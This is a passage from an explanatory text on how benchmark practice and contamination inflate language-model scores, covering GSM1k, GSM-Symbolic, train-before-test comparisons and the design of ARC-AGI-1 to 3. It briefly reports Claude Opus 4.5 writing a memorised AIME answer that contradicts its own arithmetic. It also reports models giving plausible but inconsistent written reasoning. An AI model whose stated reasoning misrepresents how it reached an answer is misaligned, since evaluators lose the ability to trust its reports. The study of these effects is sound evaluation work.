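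The leading models may have trained on GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop on the new problems, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company had filtered GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has also seen the test. The weaker models had also learned some general skill. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

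This check is expensive, and its problems can't be relied on after publication, because later models may have trained on them. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so anyone repeating the check on current models needs a new set. Those problems would also have to be harder, because the best models had already passed 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024.

### How dense practice passes these checks

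The model in the earlier example that practised on 400,000 generated puzzles would pass all three checks. None of its puzzles copies a test item, so a search for copies finds nothing. It also scores about 93% on public, private and newly written tasks, as long as they are of the same types. Comparing old and new items can reveal only that a model learned particular items.

Spiesberger and colleagues showed something close to this in an experiment. They trained Olmo 3 on copies or rewordings of half of a benchmark's items, with worked solutions, then tested it on both halves. MuSR is a set of reasoning problems told as stories, and ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

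| Benchmark | Training material | Gain on the practised half | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies or rewordings | about 20 points | about 20 points |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 11.5 points | 6.5 points |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 17 points | 9 points |
| MBPP | Rewordings | 2 points | 7 points |

Training raised the model's scores on both halves of MuSR by about 20 points, but someone comparing the halves would have found no gap and might have concluded that the model had not practised for the test. On MBPP, training on exact copies of the test problems produced a visible gap, but training on reworded versions produced a gap in the wrong direction.

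Much less practice also raised scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 items in Olmo's data are semantic duplicates of test items. When they mixed reworded MuSR items into training data at that rate, scores on unpractised items rose by 10 to 11 points. This shows that duplicates at that rate can raise scores, but not that this happened to Olmo, because they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in its data. Training on items that were merely close to MuSR in subject barely changed the score, so the practice items apparently had to share the test's way of reaching an answer.

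Finding no overlap between training tasks and a benchmark therefore doesn't show why a score rose. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated 1,535 practice tasks for models that work through a computer's command line, and checked them for overlap with benchmarks before training. An open model trained on 2,852 worked attempts at these tasks improved on all 12 benchmarks tested, which included office automation and general reasoning as well as command-line work. The range of these benchmarks, rather than the overlap check, suggests that a good part of the gain was real ability.

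### Changing the surface of the questions

A model that has learned a question's wording may fail when the wording changes. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers, keeping the steps to the answer the same. They reported that all 25 models they tested scored lower on these 5,000 variants, called GSM-Symbolic, than on the originals, and took this as a sign that the models could not really reason. In a harder version, adding one irrelevant clause to a question cut accuracy by up to 65%.

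Two years later, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the main test on 20 of these models and found a statistically significant drop in only eight. The 5,000 variants come from just 100 questions, and a model that has trouble with one version of a question will probably have trouble with the others. Treating them as 5,000 separate pieces of evidence makes a drop look more certain than it is. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range had not grown significantly. After allowing for number size, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

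Długosz and colleagues also changed the layout of the worked examples in the prompt and sometimes asked the models to answer with a short program. The remaining drops had various likely causes, including weak arithmetic and trouble tracking which number belonged to which object. Only two models had drops for which they found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data.

With only 100 original questions, a real drop of 3 or 4 points may not be statistically significant. The study also covered only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

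Newer models seem less sensitive to such changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 questions by varying amounts. The stronger models mostly handled new layouts and paraphrases, and only GPT-4o-mini, the small version of a 2024 model, collapsed when the questions contained distracting material. In *GSM-SEM* (2026), average accuracy across a range of models still fell by 1% to 14% on different altered versions of GSM8K, with the largest drops on versions that combined several kinds of change. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of leading models failing on altered competition problems, some of which experts had rewritten to exploit mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. A model that never saw the original problems can still fail the experts' versions because they are harder.

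Altered questions can also leak into training data. *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (2026) points out that GSM-Symbolic was public before Claude Haiku 4.5's training cutoff, so good results from that model may partly reflect familiarity with the variants.

### Rewriting ARC's grids

ARC's puzzles suit this check because the digits in the grids only label colours, so an evaluator can swap them without changing the logic. For example, if a puzzle's rule is that cells fall, swapping the 3s and 7s leaves that rule unchanged. But recolouring is a weak check on models built for ARC, because developers such as the NVARC team already train on recoloured copies of each puzzle.

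Replacing the digits with other symbols is a bigger change. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced 0 with an exclamation mark, 1 with a question mark and so on. They gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks both with digits and with symbols, and ran each test twice.

| Tasks | With digits | With symbols |
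|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

Since the puzzles were the same, the rules can't have become harder. Beger and colleagues conclude that models such as GPT-5.2 have overfitted to ARC's number format through training on ARC tasks. That is quite possible, and a loss of 14 points on the first version is substantial. But the loss could also arise because training data contains many grids of digits, in spreadsheets and code, and very few grids of punctuation marks. Some symbols may also merge with their neighbours when the model splits its input into tokens, which would make columns harder to count. Trying the same swap on grid problems that look nothing like ARC would help separate these causes.

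A model can also lose points when the digits are removed because it had been using them as shortcuts. Beger and colleagues asked models to state their rules on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC format. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and deleting the first two. This rule fitted the examples but produced the wrong answer. OpenAI's o3 gave a wrong or unintended rule for about 27% of its correct answers, compared with about 7% for people, who saw the grids as pictures. A model could use colour numbers like this without any practice on ARC, and it would still do worse once they were removed.

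Nor does a steady score under re-encoding rule out practice, since a developer can generate training puzzles in a hundred different encodings.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Sometimes a model's written reasoning contains something that the prompt didn't supply. ARC Prize found an example while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as digits, and neither the prompt nor the test software contained any mention of ARC or of which colour each digit stood for. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the colours that ARC assigns to 3 and 6.

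The model is unlikely to have got both colours right by luck, since matching ARC's ten colours to the ten digits at random would do so one time in 90. It also did not take the colours from the usual numbering for computer terminals, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data must be well represented in the model, since it recognised the format from the structure of the grids alone.

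The line is good evidence that Gemini 3 had been exposed to ARC material, but it doesn't establish what kind. ARC's colour code appears in published papers, program code and online discussions as well as alongside the puzzles, so the model could have learned it without training on large numbers of puzzles. Knowing the colour code also doesn't help solve a puzzle, because the rule is the same whatever the colours are called.

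The evidence also doesn't show how many points the exposure added, or whether Google intended it. The model could have written the same line whether Google had generated ARC puzzles on purpose or had collected ARC material with the rest of the public internet. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the line "one bit of evidence". Testing Gemini 3 on grids written in symbols would have been a useful next step. The published results with symbols are for GPT-5.2, so they can't show what Gemini 3 gained.

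OpenAI found a case in which the extra knowledge did affect the result. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One concerned Django, a toolkit for building websites. The hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem statement did not specify, so a sensible fix without it would have failed. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1 or 4.2. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes, and an experienced Django programmer might know it too. Such knowledge is useful in real work, but here it made the model look better at working out a fix than it was.

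A mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer can also be a sign that it has practised for a test. Claude Opus 4.5 made a mistake near the end of an AIME problem and was left with the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671. It instead wrote 237, the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation.

Such slips are easy to miss, and many models that have practised will never make one. A sentence like "the cells fall to the bottom" doesn't show whether the model has just worked out the puzzle's rule or has met it 500 times before. Written reasoning is also an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes answer yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. If a company releases only a summary of the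 reasoning, outsiders may not see slips in the full version.

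## Comparing models after giving them equal practice

An evaluator who can't find out how much each model has practised, or stop developers from practising, can still give every model the same practice before comparing scores. Older benchmarks did this automatically. ImageNet came with its own training set, so the models in a comparison had usually learned from the same photographs. Researchers later built ImageNot, a noisy collection of web data that matched ImageNet only in size, and trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch. Hardt reports that the designs ranked in the same order as before, although accuracy figures don't carry over between datasets. Hardt's book, published by Princeton University Press in October 2026, therefore treats rankings, not scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

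This arrangement ended with language models, because each developer now chooses its own training data and often keeps it secret. Hardt compares the result to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed and a better one has not, so ranking them by marks may put the weaker student first.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this problem in language models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. By "training on the test task" they mean any use of knowledge about a test in training, which is slightly broader than practice. For example, the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to resemble questions and answers, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training data partly by checking which mixes did well on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target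 Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method. A program scores a sample of documents by how close they are to benchmark examples, learns to predict these scores, and uses the predictions to filter the whole pool of training text.

Training on the test task requires no leaked test items and, unlike contamination, doesn't break a rule that all researchers accept. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

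### The lead of the newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which are models not yet tuned for chat or for following instructions, on MMLU and GSM8K. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because developers' technical reports began to mention training on the test task at about that time.

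Models trained with more computing power tend to score higher anyway, so the comparison had to allow for this. The researchers fitted the equation

score = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is the computing power used in the main training, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model scores no better than chance until log C reaches c, and then its score rises linearly with log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

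They then trained every model a little further (fine-tuned it) on the same task-like data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Each model went through the data three times.

To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) also created a head start themselves by fine-tuning copies of the older models. They compared the copies with the originals, then gave both the same further practice. The results are in the published version of the paper.

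| Comparison | Gap on MMLU | Gap on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same models after equal practice | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with and without added practice | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same models after equal practice | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

After equal practice, none of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. Fine-tuning improved the older models far more than the newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already practised.

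This is strong evidence that equal practice can erase a lead. It is somewhat weaker evidence that practice caused the newer models' lead, since their developers may have improved something else that fine-tuning also provides. The comparison is between models trained with equal computing power, so the lead's disappearance doesn't mean that models had stopped improving. For instance, Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which had taken a similar amount of computing power to train, but the newer model has about a ninth as many parameters and is much cheaper to run.

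### The same questions in another format

Two other benchmarks help to separate the effect of practice from that of memorised answers. ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions unrelated to ARC's grid puzzles, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The model doesn't see a list of options. In this format, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found no significant difference between newer and older models.

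Rewriting the same questions in MMLU's style, with four lettered options, gave the newer models a large lead. Fine-tuning every model on the MMLU practice data removed it. Putting MMLU's own questions in the cloze format also removed the newer models' lead. If these models had memorised the answers or knew more about the 57 subjects, they should have kept some of that lead. Apparently it came mostly from being better at answering multiple-choice questions.

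Among harder benchmarks, the same practice data removed the newer models' lead on MuSR and on GPQA, a science test with restricted access to its questions. But it shrank the lead by only 19% on MMLU Pro, which has ten options per question, and by 33% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice wasn't similar enough to these tests, since most of the practice questions had four options. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. This explanation is plausible, but an evaluator who always accounts for a remaining lead this way could never conclude that one model is really better.

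### Rankings and sudden abilities

Equal practice also changed the models' ranking. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the maximum was 16. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also plotted the best score at each level of computing power, and found that the improvement since November 2023 was a sixth as large after equal practice.

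The results also bear on emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability as models get larger. On MMLU, the older models scored at chance until their training used about 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B, and improved quickly beyond that. After practice on 64,000 examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, a seventeenth of the computation. A straight line relating score to the logarithm of training computation accounted for 95% of the variation between models after practice, compared with 63% before.

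The lettered format is a better explanation of emergence on MMLU than all-or-nothing marking, which other researchers had proposed. All-or-nothing marking hides any steady rise in the probability that a model gives to the right answer, but MMLU scores still rose sharply when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, which takes those probabilities into account. Small models have a strong tendency to answer "A", so a model can have learned some of the answers and still score at chance. The MMLU practice data consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, so the models could hardly have learned 57 subjects from it.

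### Do benchmarks agree after equal practice?

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark on up to 50,000 examples, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The average tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 before equal practice to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of model pairs before equal practice and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

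Fine-tuning might have produced this agreement by making the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. The base models' ranking on this measure before any practice agreed well with their benchmark rankings after practice, with an average tau of 0.78. So equal practice seems to reveal differences that existed before fine-tuning.

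Some of the agreement is unsurprising, however, because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any reasonable test will rank the largest above the smallest. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about how to rank leading models of similar size.

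### Practice without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of substitute training data can affect a model's score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several mathematics collections. Its accuracy on the same test varied by over 16% depending on the collection.

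Their alternative uses the test's own questions. The model first trains on a single question with its answer. It then answers the other questions repeatedly without seeing the correct answers, and the training rewards the answer it gives most often to each question. This training might only fit the model to those questions, so Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of a test and scored them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

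Wang and Heckel used the method to compare a mathematics model with versions of it that other researchers had trained further to reason better. In published results, these versions led by an average of 27 points, but the lead almost vanished after equal practice. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported progress came from familiarity with the tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model trained on a stronger model's answers, kept its lead, so the method doesn't make all models equal. But the added practice may also have taught the original model some reasoning, so although the experiment shows that most of the lead was easy to reproduce, it doesn't show that the lead was never real.

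### How much practice is enough?

Critics can fairly doubt that a few thousand practice examples from an evaluator will offset the millions a developer may already have used. Whether they do depends on how quickly the benefit of practice levels off. In an invented example, model X would score 45% on a test without any practice, and model Y would score 52%. Practice on a total of n examples adds 30 × (1 − e^(−n/50,000)) points, so neither model can gain more than 30. X's developer used 150,000 examples before release and Y's developer used 10,000. The evaluator then gives both models the same further practice.

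| Further practice for each model | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 57% |
| 10,000 examples | 74% | 62% |
| 50,000 examples | 74% | 73% |
| 200,000 examples | 75% | 82% |

On release, the weaker model leads by 17 points. It is still well ahead after both models get a small amount of practice, but they are almost level after 50,000 examples. After 200,000, the better model leads by 7 points, which is the true difference. Both scores are still about 30 points too high, because equal practice gives the models similar test-specific skill but doesn't remove it.

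Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if the benefit of practice levels off and the evaluator provides enough practice to reach that point. On MMLU and GSM8K it apparently did, since the older models caught up. Learning 100,000 types of puzzle takes far more examples than learning to answer with a letter, which probably doesn't take many. In the earlier example of a test with that many types, 10,000 practice tasks would leave a new model about 75 points behind one that had already practised on 400,000. An evaluator can look for this problem by increasing the practice until the gap between the models stops changing. That takes a lot of computation, and even in the original study fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours of processor time, compared with 400 for running the tests.

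### Closed models and finished products

Some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies for this, and hope that demand for such comparisons will persuade them to change. Until they do, an evaluator can put the same worked examples in every model's prompt, but this is a much weaker form of practice than training on hundreds of thousands of tasks.

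*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no fine-tuning. A language model rates every test question on 18 scales. One scale, "atypicality", measures how unusual the question is, which helps account for the possibility that a model has seen something similar. The method works with closed models, but the rating doesn't reflect what a particular company trained on. A puzzle can be rare on the internet and still be familiar to a model whose developer generated a million like it.

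Fine-tuning also changes what the evaluator is testing. Someone buying a chatbot to use as it is should look at its score before fine-tuning, including whatever it gained from earlier practice. Zhang and colleagues accept this and describe their method as a measure of a model's potential, for use alongside ordinary testing. The method suits a hospital that plans to train a model on its own records, because the model that does best on release may not do best after that training.

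### Testing adaptation after equal practice

Equal practice is poorly suited to testing whether a model can handle unfamiliar tasks. If an evaluator trained every model on a million ARC-like puzzles, few of the rules in the test would still be new. The ranking would then show which model learned most from the puzzles, rather than which could work out a new kind of rule from three examples.

An evaluator can partly avoid this by giving every model the same small amount of experience and testing how well it uses that experience. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that learn from business tasks, has 24 groups of tasks, each with five training tasks and five test tasks in the same business setting. The benchmark spreads simple rules across the training tasks and combines them in new ways in the test tasks. If the training tasks demonstrated the test procedure directly, an agent could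 improve just by copying it. If they were unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement wouldn't show that the agent couldn't learn.

This is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, because every agent learns from the same five tasks. But it equalises only the experience the evaluator provides. An agent built on a model that has already trained on thousands of similar business tasks may know most of the rules before it starts, and five more tasks will not cancel that advantage.

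## How the ARC tests were designed to resist practice

ARC's makers tried to write tasks on which practice would help little. The alternative, giving every model practice on ARC-like puzzles, would leave few unfamiliar rules to test. ARC's makers have published three versions, in 2019, 2025 and 2026, and designed each new version to close gaps that developers had found in the previous one. The table shows the winning scores on private tasks in the main competitions for the first two versions.

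| Competition | Version | Winning score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |

### ARC-AGI-1: a new rule for every task

Chollet gave every task in the 2019 version its own rule, so that a stored solution to one task would not solve another. Each task had only a few examples, because neural networks at the time usually needed thousands. The tasks required only basic ideas about objects, space and number, so extra factual knowledge gave a model no advantage. Chollet published 800 tasks for developers and kept another 100 private so that nobody could store their answers.

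The small number of examples held back neural networks for years. In the 2020 competition, no entry based on deep learning scored above 1%. Developers then scaled up their language models more than 10,000-fold by early 2024, but *ARC-AGI-2* reports that the best ARC score had reached only about 34% by then. Most of the improvement came from better handwritten operations for search programs.

In 2024, contestants got around the shortage of examples by training on synthetic puzzles they made themselves and by using test-time training. The ARChitects won with 53.5%. MindsAI scored 55.5% but was ineligible for a prize because it did not publish its code. Chollet and colleagues noted that no system that predicted output grids directly had scored above 11% without test-time training.

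Giving each task its own rule offered less protection than it seemed to, because a search through one library of simple operations can solve tasks that follow different rules. The 2020 teams used this kind of search and together solved 49% of the private tasks. Chollet and colleagues infer that basic brute-force search could have achieved the same score that year. Their estimate is slightly high, because a combined program would have had to pick a few answers per question from everything the teams' programs proposed. Even so, the winning score four years later was probably not far above what brute force could have achieved in 2020.

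ARC Prize could not test commercial models on the private set without sending its tasks to the model owners' computers, so it added a semi-private set in mid-2024. By then, contestants had already received thousands of scores on the private set and may have learned something about it from them.

*ARC-AGI-2* acknowledges several other flaws in the original ARC test. Only two people had tried the private tasks before release, and their scores of 97% and 98% are weak evidence of how an average person would do. The public evaluation tasks seemed easier than the private ones, so scores on the two sets were hard to compare. Very able people could solve nearly every task without much effort, so the test could not measure differences above that level.

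None of the original safeguards limited spending. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a language model could reach 85% by writing and checking about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of several million dollars. OpenAI's o3-preview passed 85% the same month by a different method, also at great expense. Since ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize has published the cost of each run alongside its score.

### ARC-AGI-2: the same grids with combined rules

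ARC Prize began work on the second version in late 2021 and released it in March 2025. It kept the format of coloured grids so researchers could still use their existing software. To make brute force less useful, it removed from the evaluation sets every task that a team had solved in the 2020 competition, and it wrote new tasks that combine several rules.

In an ARC-AGI-1 task, coloured cells might fall to the bottom of their columns. In an ARC-AGI-2 task, they might fall if the grid has a blue border and rise if it has a red one. They might also drop one at a time, each changing the colour of the cell it lands on, so that a solver has to go through the steps in order. Some tasks define their own symbols. In one real example, coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes act as a key, and every other shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

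Combining rules makes blind search take much more computation. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 possible two-step programs, but 10 billion with five steps. The same growth makes practice less efficient. Reviewers also compared the tasks, and if they thought a single program would probably solve two of them, they did not keep both.

ARC Prize tested the new tasks on 407 members of the public, who received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts and succeeded in 62% of them. Every task in the final evaluation sets had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. Experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles had no clear relationship with how well people did. This supports the makers' view that the tasks need no special training, at least for people.

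These results also let ARC Prize match the difficulty of the evaluation sets. It sorted the tasks into public, semi-private and private sets of 120 each, and people's average success rates on them differed by only 1 percentage point. ARC Prize's dataset page, also called *ARC-AGI-2*, says that a system's scores on the three sets should differ by less than 1 point if it has not overfitted. That can only be true on average, because a system that can solve half of all such tasks could easily score 8 points higher on one set than on another by luck.

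Models may also have seen more of the public set than of the hidden sets, because ARC Prize put new tasks mainly in the hidden sets and left already public tasks in the public set. Developers may have been training models on those older tasks for years, so the public score would not be a fair estimate of the private one even if the sets were equally difficult.

The dataset page lists 1,000 public training tasks, but Chollet and colleagues give 400 in their report on the 2025 competition. The larger figure is almost certainly right, because *ARC-AGI-3* gives the ratio of public to private tasks as roughly 10 to 1, which fits 1,000 training tasks but not 400. The figure of 400 matches the size of the first version's training set.

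### From 3% to 91%

ARC-AGI-2, the second version, was very hard for existing systems when it came out. The released o3 model, at medium effort, scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The search program that won in 2020 scored 17% on the first version and 1.6% on the second. ARC Prize regards any score below 5% as too low to mean much.

o3's 50-point drop should not be attributed entirely to practice on the first version. The 2020 program, a handwritten search that had not trained on masses of puzzles, also lost nearly all of its score. ARC Prize had removed the tasks that such programs could solve and designed new ones around the weaknesses of reasoning models. The new tasks are also harder for people, who took an average of 2.7 minutes to complete one but could solve many of the old ones almost at once. Any new test built this way will produce low scores at first, whether or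 not models had overfitted to the old one.

Scores rose sharply in 2026. In January, Chollet and colleagues wrote that reaching the 85% target had become mainly an engineering problem, and in December four teams passed it. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. With 120 tasks, luck could have moved the 2025 winner's 24% by at most about 8 points either way and Chen's 91% by about 5, so almost all of the increase is real. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

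Tuning to the private tasks is an unlikely explanation, because ARC Prize had fixed the flaw that allowed it. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, teams saw only their semi-private scores during the contest, and scores on the private set decided the winners at the end. Entries also had to run without internet access. But because the two hidden sets were so similar, anything a team learned about the kinds of task in the semi-private set would also have helped on the private set.

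The attempt to make brute force useless only partly succeeded. The old search program failed, but a much cleverer one by Case and Danger scores 13.33% on the public tasks. If it did as well on the private tasks, it would have narrowly beaten the third-placed team in the 2025 competition, which scored 12.64%.

Chen's score is well above the 66% that volunteers averaged on the tasks they attempted. However, the volunteers had only a short tutorial, while the competition teams had 1,000 training tasks, a year or more to prepare and as many synthetic puzzles as they chose to generate. The result shows that people can build a program that solves these puzzles better than an average person can, but not that the program would need as little preparation as a person for a different kind of puzzle.

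Some of the features that made ARC-AGI-2 a fair test also made it easier to practise for. The format was familiar, developers could check generated puzzles automatically because each had an exact answer, and the public and hidden sets were matched, so practice on the public tasks was relevant to the hidden ones. ARC Prize concluded that designers who want to test real generalisation must make their private tasks different in kind from anything they publish.

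### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of a few keys or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The player has to find out by trying things, and then plan a route to the goal.

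In a made-up game of this kind, the grid shows a yellow block, some grey bars and a blue ring. One key moves the block. Another seems to do nothing until the player presses it with the block beside a bar, which makes the bar disappear. When the block reaches the ring, a second level begins, in which removing one bar makes another appear elsewhere. The player has to combine this new rule with what they learned in the first level. The real games in ARC-AGI-3 also have several levels, starting with an easy one that serves as a tutorial.

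The makers tried not to reward outside knowledge. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and green never means "go". Each game's only public name is a four-character code, because a descriptive name might give away the goal. People still bring decades of experience with objects, and often with video games, so the makers also tried to avoid similarities with existing games.

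Automated checks guard against success by luck. Outside the tutorial levels, random play should not solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries. This matters because search did well in a trial competition in the summer of 2025. The winning entry used a network that learned which actions would change the screen, and it scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The second-placed entry built a map of the screens it had visited. Both tried as many actions as they could, hoping to find a win.

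Making a test interactive does not by itself make it harder to practise for. A game has a clear winning condition, so a program can check success as easily as it checks a finished grid, and a developer can write thousands of similar games and train a model on them. Interaction tests abilities that static puzzles don't, such as exploring and setting goals, but the makers needed other measures against practice.

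### Hidden games unlike the public ones

ARC Prize published far fewer tasks this time.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | none |
| Public evaluation or demonstration | 400 | 120 | 25 |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | 55 |
| Private | 100 | 120 | 55 |

The 25 public games only demonstrate the format. The 110 hidden games are deliberately out-of-distribution: they are harder, use a wider range of mechanics and have little overlap with the public ones. Training a model on many variations of the public games should therefore help much less than doing the same with ARC-AGI-2's public tasks.

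ARC Prize also checks whether the games differ enough from one another. Two games are probably too similar if a single program that plays both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs placed end to end. For example, if the shortest program for each game has 300 lines, the two together have 600, so the pair would fail the check if a single program of 300 lines or fewer could play both games.

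This standard is lenient. A program that plays both games needs at least the 300 lines required for either one alone, so the pair would fail only if 300 lines were enough for both. Two games that shared 250 lines of their solutions would need about 350 lines together, which is 42% shorter than 600. They would pass, even though a model that could already play the first game well would have learned most of what it needed for the second. In practice nobody knows the shortest possible programs, and a lot of unnecessary code in the separate programs would make the check somewhat stricter. The developers also reviewed each idea together before anyone built the game.

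The hidden games are out-of-distribution relative to the 25 public games, but not necessarily relative to games a company could invent. Anyone can see the grid size, the available actions and the basic ideas the games are allowed to use. A company that generated a million varied games within those limits might cover many of the hidden mechanics without knowing it. Hackett's objection, that developers can guess whatever a benchmark's makers do not reveal, therefore still applies, although a game's mechanics are probably harder to guess than the rule of a simple grid puzzle.

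### Scoring by the number of actions

In the first two versions, an answer was right or wrong however long the system took to find it. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need. For each level that the system completes, the score is

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

up to a cap slightly above human efficiency. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the level score is 0.01, or 1%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person earns 25%. Squaring the ratio makes wasteful exploration expensive. In official tests of leading models, ARC Prize stops the run at five times the human count to save money, so the AI in the first example would be cut off after 50 actions and score nothing for that level.

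Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An AI that completes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as a human on each, scores 25% on each of those levels and 6/15 × 25%, or 10%, for the game. The final score is the average over all games.

The human baseline for each game comes from ten people playing it for the first time. ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed a level, so it reflects somewhat better than average players because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. Participants also played about nine games per session, so most had some experience of the format before they reached any particular game.

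Counting actions penalises a system that tries everything until something works. It does much less to offset practice, because a model that has trained on 100,000 similar games will need fewer actions to recognise how a new one works. The score counts experience gained during the test, whereas Chollet's definition of intelligence also counts everything the system learned beforehand. A model can also reason for an hour between two moves without lowering its score, although the price that ARC Prize publishes will reflect the expense.

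### Two kinds of overfitting

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways of preparing for the games. One is task-specific overfitting, in which someone builds a system using knowledge of the public games and then tests it on those same games. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying moves recorded from human players. It therefore never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

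In domain-specific overfitting, a developer prepares a system for this type of game in general. The developer might train a model on large numbers of generated lookalikes, or write ARC-specific strategies into its harness, the software that sets the model's prompts, memory and tools. Such a system may do well on games it has never seen. ARC Prize earlier called the training form knowledge overfitting, but domain-specific overfitting also includes cases in which the model has not practised at all and a person has worked out the strategies for it.

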